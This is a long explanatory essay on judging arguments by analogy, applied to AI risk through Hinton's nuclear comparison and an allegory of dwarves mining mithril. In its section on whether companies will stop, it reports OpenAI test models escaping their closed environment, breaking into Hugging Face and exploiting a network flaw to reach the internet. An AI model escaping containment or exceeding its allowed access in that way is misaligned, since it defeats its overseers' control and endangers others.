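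The list also depends on which proof someone starts from. The area *x*(*c* − *x*) can be rewritten as *c*²/4 − (*x* − *c*/2)², which is largest when the bracket is zero, so this proof needs no slopes. If there were no slope test for boxes, the slope proof would give us no reason to believe the guess, but someone could still try to extend this one. So when a critic finds something missing from the target, the advocate may fairly reply with a different link, but then has to produce a new list.

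Bartha turns potential for generalisation into two conditions. At least one of the things the link depends on must be present in the target (overlap), and none may be known to be absent (a critical disanalogy), though it may be unknown whether some are present. An analogy that meets both conditions shows that its conclusion is worth investigating, the standard physicists applied in 1942 to the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. It doesn't show that the conclusion is probable.

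His reason for allowing unknown items is ingenious. Suppose a link depends on five things. All five are present in the source, three are present in the target, and nobody knows about the other two. Now imagine a time when people knew about only those three in the source. They would have been wrong to dismiss the outcome, since it was going to happen. We know as much about the target today as they knew about the source, so we would be wrong to dismiss the outcome there too. This argument is a reason to keep an open mind about the outcome, but not to expect it. It also fails if one of the two unknown items turns out to be absent from the target, because what we know about the target then no longer matches what they knew about the source.

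*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, an article in the journal *Dialogue*, objects that Bartha's criteria rely on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical". The objection is correct, and Bartha accepts that people have to apply the tests with judgement and knowledge of the subject. This is a bigger problem for AI than for geometry, because a proof shows exactly what it uses, while historians can argue for decades about what a war or a treaty depended on.

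### Rules that fix the answer

Davies and Russell hoped to do better by making some analogies as certain as deductions. Suppose Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but Bob's may well be blue even if John's is red. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, as the robins were.

According to Davies and Russell, the two inferences differ because we know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its price but not its colour. They call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. In symbols, *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ), which means that any two cases with the same values of *P*₁ to *P*ₘ also have the same value of *Q*. If such a rule holds and two cases agree on every listed factor, the conclusion follows with certainty.

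Another advantage of a determination rule over a general premise is that it doesn't make the analogy redundant. If Aristotle already knows that every war against neighbours is evil, he can condemn a war between Athens and Thebes without mentioning the Phocians. A determination rule is weaker, implying only that wars against neighbours are either all evil or all not evil, so he would still need to look at the Phocian war to find out which. Similarly, someone can know what determines the price of a Mustang without knowing the price, and has to look at John's car to learn it.

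The main objection is that people rarely know all the factors. When Schaumann guessed that meperidine would kill pain, he had no list of everything that determines whether a drug does so. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch effects that no theory predicted, so they can't begin with a complete list of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart called uniformity. This should help with rules that have exceptions, such as the rule that people's nationality determines their native language, but someone still has to find the factors.

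Determination rules are still useful for questioning an analogy, because a critic can ask the advocate whether the listed factors are enough to determine the outcome. If the advocate says yes, a single pair of cases that agree on every factor but end differently would refute the rule. If the advocate says no, the list is missing at least one factor.

### Local facts instead of rules

Norton, who treats thought experiments as ordinary arguments, doesn't think there are any general rules for good analogies. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that philosophers keep adding conditions to their schemes for judging analogies, but always leave something to intuition. He thinks an analogy is good only if some particular fact about both cases supports the inference. He calls this fact the *fact of analogy*, and thinks people should investigate it like any other.

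Norton's first example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo used his telescope to watch bright points appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and grow until they joined it. On earth, the sun likewise lights the mountain tops before the plains. Galileo concluded that the bright points were mountain tops, and calculated that some were as high as four miles.

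Norton thinks that this argument barely needs the earth, although it looks like an argument from the moon's likeness to it. Galileo could instead have used a person turning towards a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The inference depends on the moving dark patches on the moon being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and the rest is geometry. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore knows to check whether the patches are such shadows. Galileo suspected that a dense vapour surrounded the moon and affected the light, and he had to assume that it wasn't producing the bright points.

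Engineers routinely treat some analogies this way. A hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy is that the two losses are proportional, which is useful because friction is much easier to measure. Engineers test the analogy by measuring both. It is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

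Bartha objects that the fact of analogy is often what people are trying to discover. Some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms give off light the way a tuning fork gives off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They were wrong, but the idea was worth checking. On Norton's theory they had no warrant for the guess, because they had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. The box is a similar case. A general theorem covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in any number of dimensions, but people guess the answer for the box long before they know the theorem, and they wouldn't need the analogy if they knew it.

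The objection shows that Norton's theory doesn't account for every good analogy, but his practical advice still holds and complements Bartha's tests. The tests produce a list of things to look for in the target, and Norton is right that only facts about the target can show whether it has them.

### Marking each item present, absent or unknown

This suggests stating the link in the source, listing what the link depends on, and marking each item as present, absent or unknown in the target.

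Whales show why the middle step is necessary. Norton points out that living underwater is causally connected with having gills. That link depends on the animal having to get its oxygen from the water, as fish do. A whale comes up for air, so this item is absent, and the whale's fins, tail and diet of sea creatures can't make up for it. Someone who looked only for a causal link would miss this and could conclude that whales have gills. A person who had never seen a whale breathe should mark the item unknown, then watch one to find out.

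The same procedure works on a comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger that AI systems will take control from people. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023) reports that he told CNN that in a nuclear war "we all lose", that the same is true of an AI takeover, and that China and the United States should therefore be able to agree on preventing one. In another interview that week, Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he stated the argument's historical premise, that people did collaborate to make nuclear war less likely.

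Both cases have two rival great powers, an expensive technological race, a possible threat to everyone alive, and eminent scientists who regret their part in it, but none of these similarities explains why the Cold War rivals cooperated. Hinton's explanation is that both sides stood to lose, which gave each a selfish reason to prevent nuclear war. This is a proper prior association, but a shared interest doesn't produce an agreement by itself. An agreement to limit a dangerous technology plausibly depends on at least five things.

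| What an agreed limit depends on | In the case of AI |
|---|---|
| Both sides lose if the disaster happens | Present |
| Leaders on both sides believe this | Unknown |
| Both sides can agree on what counts as dangerous | Absent so far |
| Each side can check that the other is keeping to the limit | Absent so far |
| The rivals have time to reach a stable arrangement | Unknown |

The first item is present almost by definition, since a takeover means that people everywhere lose control, whoever built the machines.

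The third item was easy for nuclear weapons. Hinton himself distinguishes AI from the atomic bomb in RBC-Ukraine's *Can AI destroy humanity?*, saying that the bomb was good for only one thing and that it was obvious how it worked. AI is also good for diagnosing patients and predicting floods, and the dangerous systems may look much like the useful ones. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set a threshold at which a model needs extra caution, but there is no common benchmark.

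Satellites could photograph missile silos from the 1960s onwards, but The Korea Times lists verification against secret AI development among the things that governments still have to build. In the same CNN interview, Hinton said he hadn't signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research because China wouldn't stop if America did, and because it is very hard to verify whether anyone has stopped.

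Because there is no way to verify a pause, the analogy fails as an argument that the two countries will agree to one, however many other similarities there are. They may still agree if somebody invents a way to check, or for some reason that had no counterpart in the Cold War.

Hinton can still hope for some kind of cooperation, because not every kind needs verification. He has suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people. GZERO Media (2025) adds that if scientists in either country worked out how to do this, it might lead to real cooperation. A country that shared the method wouldn't have to check that its rival was using it, because the rival wouldn't want its own AI to take over either. There is also some direct evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI. In November 2024 they agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons shouldn't be delegated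 to AI, a limit that each has its own reasons to keep.

The second item, what the leaders believe, is the easiest to mark wrongly. Cold War leaders knew that a nuclear war would be a disaster for their own side. If we assume that today's leaders see AI the same way, we assume the answer, because the comparison was supposed to tell us how they will behave. The evidence about their beliefs is mixed. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of the technology. In September Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the opposite of Hinton's premise. Politicians don't always believe what they post, and Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS that the US government does think AI is risky but worries more about competition with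 China.

Hinton doesn't seem to count this item as present either. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview he gave to the *Guardian*, has him saying that it may take an AI "Chernobyl" to bring the world's leaders to their senses. He had in mind something like a worldwide power cut, or an attack that brings down the payment system for a week. (He made an exception for Trump, whom he didn't expect to come round.)

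The last item is unknown for a different reason. Kluth argues that rivals who repeatedly face the same dilemma can settle into a stable pattern, as the superpowers did with deterrence, but that AI is changing too fast for anything about it to be stable. Whether he is right depends on how quickly AI improves from here, the same question that gjm and the Eye's defender disagreed about.

Unknown items weaken an analogy faster than people tend to expect. If a link depends on four unknown items, each with an independent 50% chance of being present, the chance that all four are present is one in sixteen. Even if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is only about 41%.

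## Checking a story's rules: the mithril miners with numbers

An allegory's characters can fit the real situation even if its rules don't. Miller's dwarves match AI researchers, companies and governments fairly well, but Thorin's advice to Bifur also depends on how mining works. He claims that one miner adds a negligible risk, that refusing the job changes nothing because the company will hire someone else, and that no company or king will stop. These claims sound like common sense in a dialogue, so it helps to put numbers on them. All the figures for the miners are invented, because nobody knows how likely a Balrog or a runaway AI is. We can use them to check whether Thorin's conclusions follow from his premises, but not to estimate how dangerous AI is.

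### One miner's share of the risk

Suppose there are 1,000 miners, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of waking the Balrog, independently of the others. Each miner has a 0.9999 probability of not waking it in a given year, so the probability that none of them does is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance each year that at least one miner wakes it. Thorin could still truthfully tell each miner, "You are very unlikely to wake the Balrog."

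Now suppose the Balrog would kill a million dwarves. Bifur's digging makes a difference only if he wakes the Balrog in a year when nobody else does, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.9999^999, or about 0.009%. Multiplied by a million lives, that is about 90 expected deaths a year. (This is an average. He almost certainly kills nobody, but he has a tiny chance of killing everybody.)

Bifur's extra risk of dying is about one in 11,000 a year, which plenty of people would accept for a good wage. But everyone else in Middle-earth bears the same extra risk, and nobody pays them for it. So mining can be in Bifur's interest and still be harmful.

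Thorin also says that the more the others dig, the less Bifur's digging matters. This is true, but the others have to dig a lot before Bifur's digging matters much less.

| Miners, including Bifur | Chance per year that the Balrog wakes | Expected deaths that Bifur adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.7 |

Bifur's share becomes negligible only when the others are almost certain to wake the Balrog that year anyway. Thorin assumes this result when he says that if the dwarves are close to the Balrog, someone will wake it whatever Bifur does.

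His reasoning also works much less well for kings. If four kingdoms employ 250 miners each, a king who stops all his mining lowers the yearly danger from 9.5% to 7.2%. That cuts his own chance of dying by more than two percentage points, which even a completely selfish king would care about. If he keeps mining, he needs a different reason, such as fear of better-armed neighbours.

Only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, so they are more like the kings than like Bifur. This matters because the AI race is often described as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a view that a philosophy teacher disputes in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A king is in that dilemma only if he values the mithril more than the two percentage points of safety. Otherwise he does better to stop even if the other three carry on.

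### A dice roll or a filling bar

One of Miller's readers thought Thorin pictured the danger wrongly. Thorin talks as if each miner adds a tiny amount to a loading bar. The reader argued that, since nobody knows where the Balrog is, each blow of the pickaxe is more like a roll of the dice, and that dwarves who saw this might reconsider the job.

The calculation above uses dice, but a bar gives much the same answer. Suppose the Balrog lies behind exactly 10,000 miner-years of rock. A thousand miners will reach it in 10 years, and 999 miners in 10.01 years, so Bifur's absence delays them by about 3.7 days. With dice, the average wait is about 10.5 years, and his absence again adds about 3.7 days. A million dwarves who each live 3.7 days longer gain about 10,000 years of life between them. So even if the Balrog is certain to wake eventually, Bifur's share isn't negligible, as long as nobody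 takes his place.

The two pictures support different precautions. If there is a bar, digging is safe until it is full, and a depth limit would protect everyone if somebody could find the right depth. The same reader suggested that Bifur survey the mines and grade them by danger. If there are dice, no depth is safe, and the dwarves can only dig less or dig more carefully.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can change the chance by how they train and test their models. In the story, this would mean that miners don't all carry the same 0.01% risk. A miner careful enough to halve it would add about 45 expected deaths instead of 90. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that careful companies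 can build AI safely, but he is surely right that care makes some difference. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slower development.

### Who digs if Bifur doesn't

Thorin says that his company hires whatever number of miners maximises its profits, and that this number won't change if Bifur turns the job down. In the usual economic model of a labour market, the number would change.

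The model needs two numbers. The *elasticity of demand*, *d*, is the percentage by which companies cut their workforce when wages rise by 1%. The *elasticity of supply*, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of dwarves willing to mine goes up when wages rise by 1%. Suppose there are *L* miners and Bifur withdraws. Companies are now one miner short, so they bid up the wage by some small fraction *g*. At the higher wage they want *dLg* fewer miners, and *sLg* more dwarves offer to mine. The wage stops rising when these two changes together close the gap of one miner:

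*dLg* + *sLg* = 1, so *g* = 1 / (*L*(*d* + *s*))

The fall in employment is *dLg*, which comes to:

*d* / (*d* + *s*)

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 1, Bifur's refusal removes 0.5/1.5, or one third, of a job. The other two thirds go to newcomers. Since companies hire whole dwarves, a third of a job is best read as about a one in three chance that some company has one fewer miner. With 1,000 miners, the wage rises by only 0.07%, which seems too little to affect anyone's plans, but the rise applies to all 1,000 jobs.

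Thorin's answer of zero requires one of two extreme assumptions. Either companies want exactly the same number of miners at any wage, or there is an unlimited supply of equally good dwarves at the current wage. Saying that the company hires the "optimal number" doesn't help him, because that number depends on the wage. Another of Miller's readers made the first assumption harder to believe by inventing Mothril, an alloy with about 80% of mithril's strength that needs very little mithril. If companies can switch to such an alloy, demand for miners is more elastic. If the elasticity of demand is 2, Bifur's refusal removes two thirds of a job.

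Thorin also argues that if Bifur mines gold instead, he takes a job from a gold miner, who is then free to mine mithril. This assumes that Bifur displaces a whole gold miner and that the gold miner always chooses mithril. Suppose he displaces two thirds of a gold miner on average, and half of those displaced look for work in mithril. Then a third of a miner returns to the mithril labor pool, and mithril employment still falls, but by two ninths of a job instead of a third.

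There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of the elasticity of supply for skilled AI researchers. It is probably low over a few months, because training a researcher takes years, as Bifur points out about miners. If *s* is 0.1 and *d* is still 0.5, a refusal removes 83% of a job. Over a decade, high pay can draw many more people into the field, and if *s* is 5, a refusal removes only 9%. One reader wanted to reach people before they specialise, since few will abandon a career after years of training. Another asked for even one example of a field that people had avoided this way, and nobody in the thread gave one.

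The number of researchers also isn't quite the right thing to measure. AI companies now use their own models for research, so they may be able to replace a missing researcher with a machine and keep digging just as much with fewer dwarves. On the other hand, someone who refuses a job can influence a company without leaving it short of staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, and since the recruits all went to work at an AI company, it supports choosing a careful mine more than it supports leaving mining.

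If Bifur's refusal reduces mining by only a third of one job, it saves about 30 expected lives a year instead of 90. This refutes Thorin's claim that refusing saves none, but it doesn't show that Bifur should refuse. Thorin also suggests that Bifur give his extra income to the needy or to the wizard. Giving to the needy would have to save about 30 lives a year to make up for his digging, which would be hard with one dwarf's wages. Giving to the wizard could more easily save that many. In a population of a million, it would only need to lower the yearly danger by 0.003 percentage points, or about one part in 3,000 of the original 9.5%. If donations from all 1,000 miners would together cut the danger by a third, Bifur's own donation would roughly make up for his digging.

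So Thorin may be right about the job if the wizards achieve enough for the money. One reader thought a dedicated group of wizards was more likely to succeed than Thorin allowed, and wanted to redo the analysis on that basis. But if every miner reasons this way and donates, the yearly danger falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, whereas it would be zero if they all stayed at home. A choice that breaks even for each miner, given what the others do, can still be terrible for all of them together. As another reader replied, it also matters how much time the miners leave the wizards.

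### Whether a company or a king will stop

Thorin's third claim is the easiest to compare with real events, because some AI companies did stop for a while in 2026. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models being tested escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

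OpenAI paused a second time after a second escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20 a research model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and described the pause that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

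So companies will sometimes stop, even on their own and at some expense, but the pauses were short. In the kingdoms with 250 miners each, an 11-day halt by one king prevents about 7.5 miner-years of digging and about 680 expected deaths, or fewer if his miners dig faster afterwards to catch up. A halt can do more good if he uses it to make the mine safer. If better equipment then cuts his miners' risk by a tenth for a year, that prevents about 2,300 more expected deaths. OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its models, and it estimates that the monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

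The race also went on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports, less than seven weeks after its second pause ended. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. On November 30 it announced that it was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company meanwhile released its products on schedule. This supports Thorin's worry that dwarves who agree to stop would cheat, since rivals who can't check a delay have little reason to match it. It doesn't show that the delay is fake, and the article accepts that Anthropic moved something.

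Thorin gets one thing wrong in a way that helps Miller. He thinks the rich dwarves keep digging because they can't emotionally accept that their life's work may be dangerous, but the people who run AI companies openly say that theirs may be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, but calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Thorin says almost the same about well-meaning leaders who keep mining so that their people stay free, so the mining could continue even if the dwarves weren't in denial.

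There is less evidence about the kings. Thorin predicts that any king who stopped the mining would be "laughed out of office". In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It hasn't become law (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026). The bill shows that some politicians will propose a ban, but not that a government will impose one or survive doing so. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would use it to seek a deal with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as he could without losing the race. So even he accepts that a king may not be able to stop alone for long.

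Thorin needs the strong version of his claim to tell Bifur that they are doomed whatever he does. If companies sometimes stop, then warnings and resignations might make them stop sooner or for longer, so Bifur's choice could affect more than his own digging. OpenAI talked of slowing down after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, but also after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it's hard to know how much the resignations mattered. A weaker rule, that no company or king will stop for long while rivals carry on, fits the events of 2026 much better. It is also enough for Miller's main point, that the mining would go on even if the danger were real.

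The readers who thought the story fits climate change just as well were right about this weaker rule. Climate change also lets us test the rule, because people have been trying to limit emissions for decades. Like a king who restricts mining at a cost, the European Union has made large emitters pay for their carbon dioxide since 2005, and ridicule has not driven its leaders from office. Yet the world emits more now than it did then.

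The dwarves get much less warning of the Balrog than people get of climate change. With 1,000 miners, there is a 37% chance of ten quiet years in a row even if the Balrog is real. A dwarf who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it exists should still put the chance at 27% after those ten years, though many of his neighbours will have stopped worrying. OpenAI's pauses came after its models had visibly broken out, so they are poor evidence that a company would stop for a danger that gave no such warning.

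## When the conclusion may count for or against an analogy

A reader may find nothing wrong with a story's set-up and rules and still not believe its conclusion. According to the Eye's defender, this disbelief shouldn't affect whether the reader calls the story a good analogy, because the quality of an analogy depends only on its set-up and rules.

The defender is right that hoping for a conclusion isn't evidence for or against it. Suppose a dwarf hopes there is no Balrog under the mountain because he owns shares in Thorin's company. He would hope this whether or not there was one. The same is true of an AI investor who hopes that AI will turn out well, and of a pundit who has predicted disaster for years and wants to be right.

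Letting the conclusion count also seems to defeat the purpose of arguing by analogy, which is to learn about a case we don't yet understand. A reader who accepts an analogy only when she already believes its conclusion won't learn anything from it.

But believing that a conclusion is false is different from wishing it were, because a belief can rest on evidence. Someone who works out from a map that a walk takes ten minutes, but remembers that it took an hour yesterday, has good reason to suspect the map. A story's outcome can count in the same way if there is independent evidence about that outcome.

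### How unlikely the conclusion can be

In one version of the mithril story, the Eye squashes the Balrog. Its set-up matches the real case if state security services would notice a dangerous AI in time and want to stop it. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance of this, and a 90% chance that somebody stops the AI if so, must think the overall chance that somebody stops it is at least 63% (0.7 × 0.9). Her figure can be higher, since the developers might stop the AI even if the security services miss it. It can't be higher than 93%, because she already accepts a 7% chance (0.7 × 0.1) that the set-up matches and nobody stops the AI.

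If M means that the set-up matches and C is the conclusion, the general rule is:

*P*(C) ≥ *P*(M) × *P*(C given M)

Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, works through several constraints of this kind, which apply to any subject.

Now suppose the reader has also studied how governments dealt with earlier dangerous software, and from that evidence estimates only a 10% chance that anyone stops the AI. Her figures contradict each other, so she has to change at least one.

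| What she changes | Chance that the set-up matches | Chance of the conclusion if it does | Lowest possible chance of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her view of the set-up | 11% | 90% | 10% |
| Her view of the rules | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| Her view of the conclusion | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| A little of everything | 50% | 60% | 30% |

If she keeps the 10% and the 90%, the chance that the set-up matches is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. That maximum assumes that nobody could stop the AI if the set-up didn't match. If there is a 5% chance that somebody could in that case, the chance of a match falls to about 6%.

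So a conclusion can count heavily against a set-up, but only if the evidence against the conclusion is separate from the evidence about the set-up. If the reader expects the AI to escape just because she doubts that the security services would notice it, that doubt is about the set-up. She should have allowed for it in the 70%, and if she didn't, she should correct the 70% instead of treating the doubt as separate evidence.

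A conclusion can also count in an analogy's favour. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the set-up matches. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody would stop a dangerous AI if the set-up matches, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If such an AI appears and somebody stops it, the chance that the set-up matched rises to about 81%. If she had thought the chance of somebody stopping it was 90% either way, the outcome would be no evidence about the set-up, and the figure would stay at 70%. Someone who accepts a story because its conclusion is probable can't then use the story as further evidence for that conclusion.

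### Which figure should change

Two people may agree that if the Eye's set-up matches, somebody will stop a dangerous AI. One thinks it matches and concludes that somebody will. The other is sure nobody will and concludes that it doesn't match. Logicians call the first inference *modus ponens* and the second *modus tollens*, and philosophers have a saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Both forms are valid, so, as Williamson points out, we can't use logic to choose between them.

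Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes an example about birds in an oil spill. If you would pay $3 to clean one bird nearby, it seems you should pay at least as much to clean thousands of distant ones. But someone who wouldn't pay anything for the distant birds can reason in reverse and conclude that they shouldn't pay $3 for the nearby one either.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made this reversal famous. When other philosophers argued that time is unreal, Moore replied that in that case he hadn't had his breakfast before his lunch, and he knew that he had. In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan draws the lesson that all a proof can do is let people compare the plausibility of its premises with the plausibility of denying its conclusion. On Lycan's account, one of these proofs relied on the assumption that being past or future is a property an event has by itself, not a relation to anything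 else. Moore remembered his breakfast and always ate it before lunch, which is much better support than anyone has for an assumption like that, so he could reject the proof without knowing which premise was false.

The reversal doesn't always work. Barry Stroud, a philosopher whom Lycan disputes, imagines an apprentice detective investigating the murder of a duke. Working from a list of people in the house supplied by the duke's secretary, the apprentice rules out everyone except the butler. The master detective then says that someone might be missing from the list. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply that the list must be complete because the butler did it. The apprentice's confidence about the butler comes from the list, whereas Moore's confidence about his breakfast didn't come from a theory of time.

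Which figure should change depends on where each one came from. The reversal is usually weaker in debates about AI than it was for Moore, because nobody has yet lived through the arrival of a superintelligent AI, so neither "it will obviously be fine" nor "it will obviously kill us" is based on direct experience.

A conclusion that seems obviously false doesn't by itself count against an analogy either. Lycan accepts that science has overturned common sense, by showing that the earth moves and that a granite boulder is mostly empty space. Susanna Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that philosophy can do so too, and rejects the view that judgements about particular cases should always override general principles that conflict with them.

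Gwern warns that the reversal can be used to justify fanaticism, since a person who is sure enough of a belief can use it to dismiss any evidence against it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares a religious believer to someone who faces convincing evidence that they committed a crime but remembers not committing it. The accused has good reason to distrust the evidence because of that memory. But by the same reasoning, a believer who takes the biblical account of creation literally could treat all of geology as misleading.

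Very small probability estimates are especially suspect. Derek Parfit argued that, if current cosmology is right, the chance of a universe suited to life arising by coincidence is below one in a billion billion. He thought even atheists couldn't consider God that improbable. William Flesch replied that it is far more likely that cosmology is wrong somewhere. Similarly, if someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in a billion, the chance that they have made a mistake is surely higher than that, so they shouldn't use the figure to reject a story that otherwise seems to fit.

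Williamson suggests that two sides who are stuck look for support available to both, such as ordinary standards of what is reasonable. Most people would think it unreasonable to deny that you know you have a hand, so anyone who denies it has more to explain. But Williamson admits that this doesn't help when ordinary standards cover neither side's claim. They surely don't cover claims about superintelligence, so the two sides need evidence about AI that both accept.

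A reader who is right to reject the conclusion should still look for the flaw in the argument. Gary Drescher, whom Gwern quotes, distinguishes *countering* an argument, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion, from *invalidating* it, which means finding the false premise or bad step. If someone adds up a table of numbers by rows and then by columns and gets different totals, checking the rows again won't show what went wrong with the columns. Similarly, a reader who cuts the match from 70% to 11% should try to say which part of the set-up she now thinks is missing from the target.

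### Proving that a perfect island exists

Sometimes people can show that an argument has a bad step, even though they can't find it, by using the same reasoning to reach an absurd conclusion about something else. Gaunilo and Anselm argued over a case of this in the eleventh century, in *In Behalf of the Fool*.

Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even someone who denies that God exists understands these words, so God exists at least in that person's mind. Existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the mind alone. So if God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

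Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, asked readers to consider a lost island more excellent than every other land. One could then argue that the island exists in our minds, because we understand the description, and that it must also exist in reality, because otherwise any real country would be more excellent. Gaunilo said that if someone offered this proof seriously, it would be hard to know whether that person or anyone who accepted it was the greater fool.

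Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, finds that Anselm's argument for God and Gaunilo's argument for the island have identical logic. Anyone who accepts the first but rejects the second therefore needs a premise that is true of God and false of the island. Speaks also points out that even if Gaunilo is right, he shows only that Anselm's argument goes wrong somewhere.

Anselm promised to find the lost island and hand it over to anyone who could apply his reasoning to anything except that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Plantinga more recently gave a specific difference between God and the island. Knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything, but an island could always have more palm trees. "The greatest conceivable island" therefore makes no more sense than "the largest number".

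The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* answers that at some point more palm trees make an island overcrowded, so there may be a best balance of trees, beaches and everything else. Danielyan's *On behalf of St Anselm* defends Plantinga by arguing that for any island of the ideal size for some number of inhabitants, we can conceive of a greater one with room for one more. This assumes that room for more inhabitants makes an island greater, and people who go to islands for peace and quiet may disagree.

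The Encyclopedia also has an example that Plantinga's difference doesn't answer, even if it answers the island one. An exam with a maximum mark has a greatest conceivable score, and Anselm's reasoning would prove that this score exists in reality too, although on many exams nobody gets full marks.

Pima Open's *Refutation by Analogy* explains that the method also works on arguments that only make their conclusions probable, though the judgement then depends more on content than on form. Cotra's chimpanzee can be used this way against the argument that an AI model will stay friendly because it has been friendly so far, since the owners of a charming baby chimpanzee could make the same argument about their pet.

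Readers can test Thorin's advice this way without any labour economics. A hired killer could also reason that the client will find someone else if he refuses, so he may as well take the money and give some of it to the needy. Most people would reject the killer's reasoning, so they should either find a relevant difference between him and Bifur or distrust Thorin's reasoning too. Thorin could insist that the killer is right, but then he would accept an absurdity to save his argument, which Moore refused to do.

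### Endings that happened and endings that someone wrote

One of Miller's readers joked that Tolkien had originally let the Balrog win and wipe out Middle-earth, but changed this "realistic" ending because it was unsatisfying. An author can revise the ending of an invented story, but not that of a historical event like the Cold War.

In an analogy from history, the outcome is one of the premises, so it has to be accurate. Hinton's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons starts from the claim that the rival powers worked together to make nuclear war less likely. Critics can check this against the records, and if it were false, the analogy would fail however closely AI resembled nuclear weapons.

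A recorded outcome is also evidence about the rules. Suppose we think two theories are equally likely. The hopeful theory is that rivals who fear the same disaster agree on limits 80% of the time, and the gloomy theory is that they do so only 20% of the time. If we learn that two such rivals agreed, our confidence in the hopeful theory should rise from 50% to 80%. If we read a novel in which two such rivals agree, our confidence should stay at 50%, because a novelist could write that scene whichever theory was correct.

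A single recorded outcome may still have been a fluke, and some outcomes are more likely than others to leave a record. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but if a full-scale one had happened, few historians would have survived to draw analogies from it.

An invented ending can't confirm an allegory's rules, but it can fail to follow from them. When Miller's readers argued about whether the joke had used "realistic" correctly, gjm suggested that the word meant likely to happen given the story's premises. This is a good standard for any allegory. Thorin explains why each king would lose by restricting mining, so if Miller had ended the dialogue with the kings signing a treaty, readers could fairly have complained that the ending didn't follow from the story's own rules.

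### Surprising endings

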